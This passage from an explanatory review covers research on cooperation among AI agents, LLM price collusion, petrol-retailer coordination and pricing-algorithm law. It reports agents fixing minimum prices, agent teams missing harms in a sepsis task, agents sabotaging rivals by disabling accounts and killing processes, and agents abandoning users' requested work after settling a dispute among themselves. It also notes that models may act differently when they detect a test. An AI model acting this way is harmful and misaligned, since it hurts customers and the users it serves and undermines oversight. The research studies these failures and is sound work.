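Experiments in which language models write the next generation's strategies also need a comparison group where earnings do not affect survival. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the top-earning half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. The models might drift in these directions each time they write a new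 strategy, whatever the agents earn. The comparison group would separate this drift from the effect of selection.

### Are simple games worth running?

Some researchers in cooperative AI argue that testing current models on more prisoner's dilemmas will reveal little about how deployed agents will behave. The games are much simpler than real work, and in more complex scenarios it is hard to tell a cooperative agent from a merely capable one. Models' training data probably includes discussions of these well-known games, and small changes in wording can alter the models' choices. A model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goal, which would give false reassurance about more capable successors. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

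These critics would rather measure the properties of agents that affect cooperation, such as whether an agent keeps commitments when keeping them lowers its own payoff, how well it judges a partner's trustworthiness, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would study how each property changes the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure how strongly a given model has it. They could test each property with many tasks, so that the result depends less on any one game. Simulated dilemmas would still be useful for checking predictions based on the properties. The approach depends on choosing the right properties, and researchers might miss an important one.

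CoopEval answers some of these objections better than others. Tewolde and colleagues removed the games' names and replaced the actions with neutral labels, but the models still did best in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training data. The charge of incompetence is weaker for these models than for earlier ones, because they defected when defecting gave them a higher payoff, and under the mechanisms they usually justified their choices in their reasoning by self-interest and what other rational players would do.

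The benchmark is meant to compare mechanisms rather than test the models' character. It keeps the models and games the same and changes only the mechanism, so it can show which mechanisms are easiest for models to use. Tewolde calls the results "a starting point rather than a verdict" and is working on tests with deceptive and exploitative partners. He also hopes to extend the comparison to richer environments, including markets in which agents trade.

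The researchers ran each combination only three times, so only the averages over many combinations are reliable. Claude's average in the public goods game with contracts was 0.85 points, plus or minus 0.62. Varying δ between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to cooperation under repetition, but all of those values are above the running game's risk-dominance threshold of 2/3, so the test cannot show whether the models would stop cooperating if the future were too short. The researchers also told every model to maximise its points, an instruction that a deployed assistant may not have.

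### Teams doing realistic work

Experiments with realistic tasks support part of the critics' case by showing that agents can fail as a group even when none of them chooses to defect. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that teams of AI agents could behave less ethically than a single agent built on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why, using five Claude models. The agents in each team shared a goal, so they had no conflict of interest.

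In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. When the agents ran on the preview model Mythos, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results when working alone, or in one kind of team, therefore do not predict how it will behave in another kind of team.

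Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members tested the complete system less often than single agents and were less likely to fix a harm they noticed. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Peer review and group chats did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the system.

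*Worse Together* adds conflicts of interest, since each agent serves a different user. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator in 77 scenarios. The scenarios covered the shared computing budget described at the start, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging software changes before a deadline. In the merge queue, the coordinator achieved 92–93% of the best possible value and the teams about 80%.

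"Defection" is a poor description of some failures in the group orders. One user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of the teams' completed cases, the request had been sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the rule.

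Direct messages did not always help. In the clinic, teams built on Opus 5 succeeded 81% of the time without them and 70% with them. The team's success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when every agent was told not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from any caller and to finish the booking before ending the call.

No remedy worked everywhere. Adding a leader helped with the shared computing budget, but letting only a team leader place the order did almost nothing for group orders. A prisoner's dilemma could not have revealed these problems, but changing the rules while keeping the models the same, as in CoopEval, led to fixes.

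### People who expect others to use AI

AI can also affect cooperation between people. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) ran an online experiment with participants recruited through the University of Bonn. Groups of four played a public goods game in which each person had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member. Among participants who were not allowed to use AI, the main comparison was between those who knew that nobody in their group could use it and those who knew that some members might.

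People who thought others might consult AI contributed 7.39 tokens on average, 22% fewer than the 9.53 in the other group. In a second game, the group's payoff depended on its least hard-working member, so people had reason to work hard if they expected everyone else to. Effort fell by 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.40, although the researchers had thought that access to AI might increase people's confidence in the others.

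People remained about as willing to match what others did, but they felt more distant from group members who might use AI. In the public goods game, they also thought those members would consider a lower contribution appropriate. People who would cooperate with cooperators held back because they expected less of the others, which resembles the problem that signals are supposed to solve. Each game lasted only one round, so nobody could learn from experience whether the others deserved more trust.

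Other evidence is mixed. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) found less trust, cooperation and coordination among 3,552 people when AI made their partner's decision. Atella-Suri and Kube note that this happened only when people knew AI was deciding, not when they were unsure. They also cite an experiment in which giving one player an AI assistant did not significantly change overall cooperation, though the other players saw the assisted player as more competitive and less warm. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how members behave, not on whether they are labelled human or AI.

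## Keeping cooperation between agents from harming outsiders

The running game counts only the payoffs of its two agents. It also describes price-fixing if the agents are sellers with a shared customer, where cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one.

| | Sellers' total payoff | Customer's payoff | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge the high price** | 4 | 3 | 7 |
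| **One undercuts the other** | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **Both charge the low price** | 2 | 6 | 8 |

When both sellers charge the high price instead of the low one, together they gain 2 points and the customer loses 3. The combined total for all three falls because the customer gives up some purchases that would have been worth making at the low price. Collusion is cooperation like this, which benefits the agents at the expense of outsiders.

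The earlier conditions for stable cooperation do not include the customer's payoff, so they also apply to sellers who fix prices. Grim trigger still works when δ is at least 1/2, a seller can show that it is patient by raising its price first, and a penalty above 1 removes the temptation to undercut. Making agents better at cooperating therefore also makes them better at fixing prices.

Two of the earlier examples of successful signalling were harmful in this way. In Yao and colleagues' auction, two agents that lowered their bids from 0.5 to 0.1 gained 0.4 each, and the resource's seller would have lost 0.8. In their production game, two agents cut their output from 5 to 3.75 each and gained 6.25 in total. If the payoffs come from an ordinary market in which the price falls by 1 for each extra unit, the buyers lost about 21.9.

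The customer in the running game could break up the collusion by paying a seller to undercut. At δ = 0.8, a seller facing grim trigger expects 10 from keeping its price high and 7 from undercutting, so a reward of slightly more than 3 would be enough. The customer would gain an expected 14 from the lower prices. But a real market usually has many customers with little at stake individually, and they face a social dilemma of their own because each would rather let somebody else pay the reward.

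### How petrol retailers coordinated without talking

*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studies 15 years of petrol prices in Perth, Western Australia, using about 1.6 million daily prices from 687 stations. A state programme required each station to submit its next day's price by 2 pm and keep it for 24 hours, and published all the prices to help drivers shop around. It also meant that retailers set their prices simultaneously once a day and could see exactly what their rivals had charged, much like players in the repeated games of the theory.

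Perth's petrol prices moved in cycles, jumping by about 11 cents a litre and then falling a little each day until the next jump, which could come on any day of the week. In April 2009, BP, the largest chain with 22% of stations, began raising its prices every Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex moved its increases to Fridays, and BP's other rivals followed. BP kept leading on Wednesdays for four months, although this left its prices 10–15% above its rivals' for two days a week. It then switched to Fridays too, and the cycle became unstable.

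BP restored the pattern in March 2010. For one week it skipped its Wednesday increase and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week, BP went back to leading on Wednesday with some of its stations, and Caltex, Woolworths and Coles raised their prices on Thursday. By January 2011 BP was leading with only 12 to 16 stations, which limited what it lost by going first.

BP tested whether its rivals still needed the Wednesday signal. About ten weeks after the March change, it again waited until Thursday to raise prices. Caltex did the same, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, so BP went back to leading on Wednesdays. When it repeated the test later, both followed on Thursday. After five repeats, BP stopped leading altogether in August 2012, more than three years after the transition began. The retailers had also settled on cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day between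 increases. Byrne and de Roos suggest that such simple rules are easier to communicate and make defections easier to identify.

The average margin rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of this rise was a national trend. Perth's margin rose by 3.49 cents, or 64%, relative to other Australian cities, though the estimate is as low as 19% with other periods and samples. Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out phone calls between the companies, but the gradual change and BP's experiments suggest that the companies communicated through their prices.

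A newer study, *Negotiating Coordination*, examines petrol retailers in Melbourne, which had more to bargain over. The large retailers watched one another's prices through a private data service called Informed Sources. The study documents a five-year transition to a new pricing pattern, with repeated price wars, a 30% rise in margins and eventually a federal antitrust case. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, based on a talk by Byrne, describes the bargaining.

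Coles and BP raised their prices first, and Woolworths followed some hours later, winning customers in the meantime. The delay was in effect its reward for going along. When the delay grew too long, the dominant retailer let prices collapse, on one occasion selling below wholesale cost for four weeks. Byrne interprets this as the rejection of an offer as well as a punishment, since it showed Woolworths that two extra hours were too many. After about 18 months of instability, the retailers adopted a pattern in which the leader raised prices at a few stations and waited for the others to match before going further. They used no phone calls, whereas members of a petrol cartel in Quebec had made as many as 65 in a day to coordinate one increase.

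### Sellers run by software

People chose the prices in Melbourne, but Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple programs could reach a similar result. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews this work, in which two Q-learners, the table-keeping learners described earlier, sold competing products. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one undercut the other, both charged low prices for a while and then returned to the high one.

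In a field study of German petrol stations, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had simply helped each station set a better price, adopting it alone should have been enough to raise a station's margin.

Language models need far less practice to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit, and the agents quickly reached high prices without communicating. The agents' written plans often mentioned the risk of a price war.

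Lee extended this test to markets with four sellers, using the cheapest Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models with little or no reasoning. Each market ran for 200 periods, with 20 runs of each combination. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' total profit was 2.05. If one seller undercut to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's would fall to 0.08, so the sellers faced a social dilemma. In the table, 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the highest joint profit.

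| The four sellers | Share of the possible gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers failed to collude, but their customers paid the most. Their prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, which hurt sellers and customers alike. Using different companies' models is not a dependable safeguard either, since Gemini and Claude sellers did better together in mixed markets than either did with copies of itself.

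Differences in the sellers' aims and information seem to matter more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on DeepSeek-R1 compete on price. Two agents told to care about long-run profit charged 22% above the competitive price, while two told to care only about the present charged about the competitive price. A pair with one of each charged 10% above it. Two patient agents charged 7% above it when one of them could see less market data. Groups of three, four and five patient agents charged 36%, 11% and 3% above it, so adding a third seller did not help customers.

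### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic does not report how far these prices were above the competitive level, so the experiment does not measure how much customers would have lost.

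In another experiment, cooperation between agents helped outsiders. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. Agents built on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search, and in the core code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would protect the software's users better than using either alone.

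In a third experiment, three copies of a model received conflicting orders to translate the same program into different programming languages, and none initially knew about the others. The agents soon began sabotaging one another, for example by disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours.

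In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they settled the dispute with a performance contest, and the losing agents abandoned the work their users had requested. A truce between agents can therefore harm the people they represent, who had no say in its terms.

### Whether learned collusion is too slow or too fragile to matter

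Some economists doubt that the early results with learning algorithms show real coordination. In Lee's summary of the dispute, Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that prices can stay high because the programs explore too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that the outcome depends on whether a program also learns from what other prices would have earned.

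The most extensive recent test supports the doubters on ordinary learning algorithms. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven such algorithms in a market where customers always bought the cheaper of two identical products. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB had reached competitive prices. Two copies of UCB kept prices close to the maximum. Algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle.

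That slowness does not protect customers, because these algorithms were slow to learn to compete. A seller that changed its price every 15 minutes would need almost three years to complete 100,000 periods, and customers could be overpaying for much of that time. Slow learning is also no longer much of an obstacle to collusion, since Lee's all-Claude markets settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods.

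The outcome does depend on the algorithm, and for language models it depends on how a company deploys them. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using the same model. In one, the agent saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every period. When two such agents competed, customers kept 15% of the available gains from trade. In the other, the agent saw only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing every 25 or 50 periods, and customers kept 95%. Separate tests in a market with differentiated products suggested that the difference in information was the main cause, since hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history each roughly halved the price increase.

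But sellers choose the deployment, and they have little reason to choose the one that is best for customers. Hiding rivals' prices from an agent also may not keep prices competitive against every rival. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could not see its rival's prices with one that could. The uninformed agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, compared with a competitive range that ended at about 0.13 and a maximum of 0.36.

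Evidence is mixed on whether instructions prevent collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that small changes in wording substantially altered prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. But in *Institutional AI* (2026), which studied sellers that chose quantities, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while an outside enforcement mechanism did. Designers should therefore test how agents behave under an instruction instead of relying on its wording.

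### Telling useful cooperation from collusion

The most direct way to test whether cooperation harms outsiders is to add up the payoffs of everyone affected, with and without the cooperation. Most experiments in this field base their scores only on the agents' payoffs, so they would count successful price-fixing as full cooperation. The designer of a simulation can calculate the competitive price and the customers' losses, but nobody knows the competitive price in a real market, so an investigator needs a comparison, such as the one Byrne and de Roos had in other Australian cities.

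**Testing whether sellers punish undercutting.** A tester can lower one seller's price for a single round and watch how the others respond. Competing sellers may also cut their prices, but only as far as is profitable at the time. A deeper cut, followed by a joint return to high prices, suggests punishment. Calvano and colleagues found this pattern. Selling petrol below wholesale cost for four weeks is also hard to explain except as punishment.

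Sellers can harm customers even when they rarely punish each other for undercutting. After the first 30 periods of Lee's markets, Gemini cut its price after only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude after only 18%. Their high prices seem to have depended more on habit than on threats, so a more alert rival could have exploited them. Until such a rival appeared, though, customers paid just as much as if threats had kept prices high.

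Closing a signalling channel can help show whether sellers were using it to coordinate. If prices then fall, they probably were. If prices stay high, the sellers may have another channel, as Anthropic's agents did in the public listings. The test can also mislead if only some sellers lose the channel.

Australia's competition regulator sued Informed Sources and the retailers in 2014. Coles left the service under the settlement, but Informed Sources collected its prices by hand and kept supplying them to Coles's four large rivals. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) found that margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at the others, increases of roughly 50%. Coles could no longer react quickly, so it changed its prices less often. This in effect committed it to high prices, and its rivals could safely price just below them. Coles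 lost a third of its market share but still earned 4% more, and the rivals' profits rose by 38–77%. The settlement was meant to increase competition, but it raised the retailers' profits by an estimated 33 million Australian dollars a year.

Punishment and dependence on a communication channel show only that agents are cooperating. Two agents that share a computing budget fairly may also punish cheating and need to exchange messages. Whether their cooperation is harmful depends on who it leaves worse off, so a tester has to check this separately.

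### The law on pricing algorithms in late 2026

American antitrust law prohibits agreements to fix prices, but companies that independently arrive at the same high price do not necessarily break it. Most cases about algorithms therefore concern competitors that share a pricing service. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against hotels in Atlantic City. According to the complaint, as described in Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the hotels gave a common platform current private data, knew that their competitors did the same, and usually followed its recommended prices. The court held that these allegations were enough for the case to proceed but did not decide whether they were true.

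The Justice Department takes a similar approach. In September 2026, one of its officials, Daniel Glad, told companies to find out what data their pricing tools use, where the results go and whether the tools pool competitors' private information. He also urged them to apply for leniency at the first sign of wrongdoing. Leniency is somewhat like the customer's reward in the running game, because it gives a cartel member a reason to defect. By November, the department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, had led to another proposed settlement with a large landlord, and a group of states was pursuing its own claims.

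California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "common" pricing algorithms, meaning those that have at least two users and draw on competitors' data, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and also bans coercing others into adopting its prices. It makes lawsuits easier to start because, under the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint must show that an agreement is plausible but need not rule out independent action. New York's earlier law is narrower because it concerns residential rents, as Adams James, Ohana and Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763*.

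These rules are poorly suited to agents that learn to keep prices high by watching public listings. California's definition of a common algorithm does not apply if each seller has its own pricing tool, and there may be no agreement to prosecute. Australia has since changed its law to cover some coordination without explicit communication, according to UNSW BusinessThink.

Even when agents make an explicit deal, as Anthropic's did on minimum prices, a court would have to decide whether it counts as an agreement between their owners, who might not have known about it. Penalising whichever seller raised its price first would not be enough either. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, while Claude and DeepSeek priced slightly below it and made more money.
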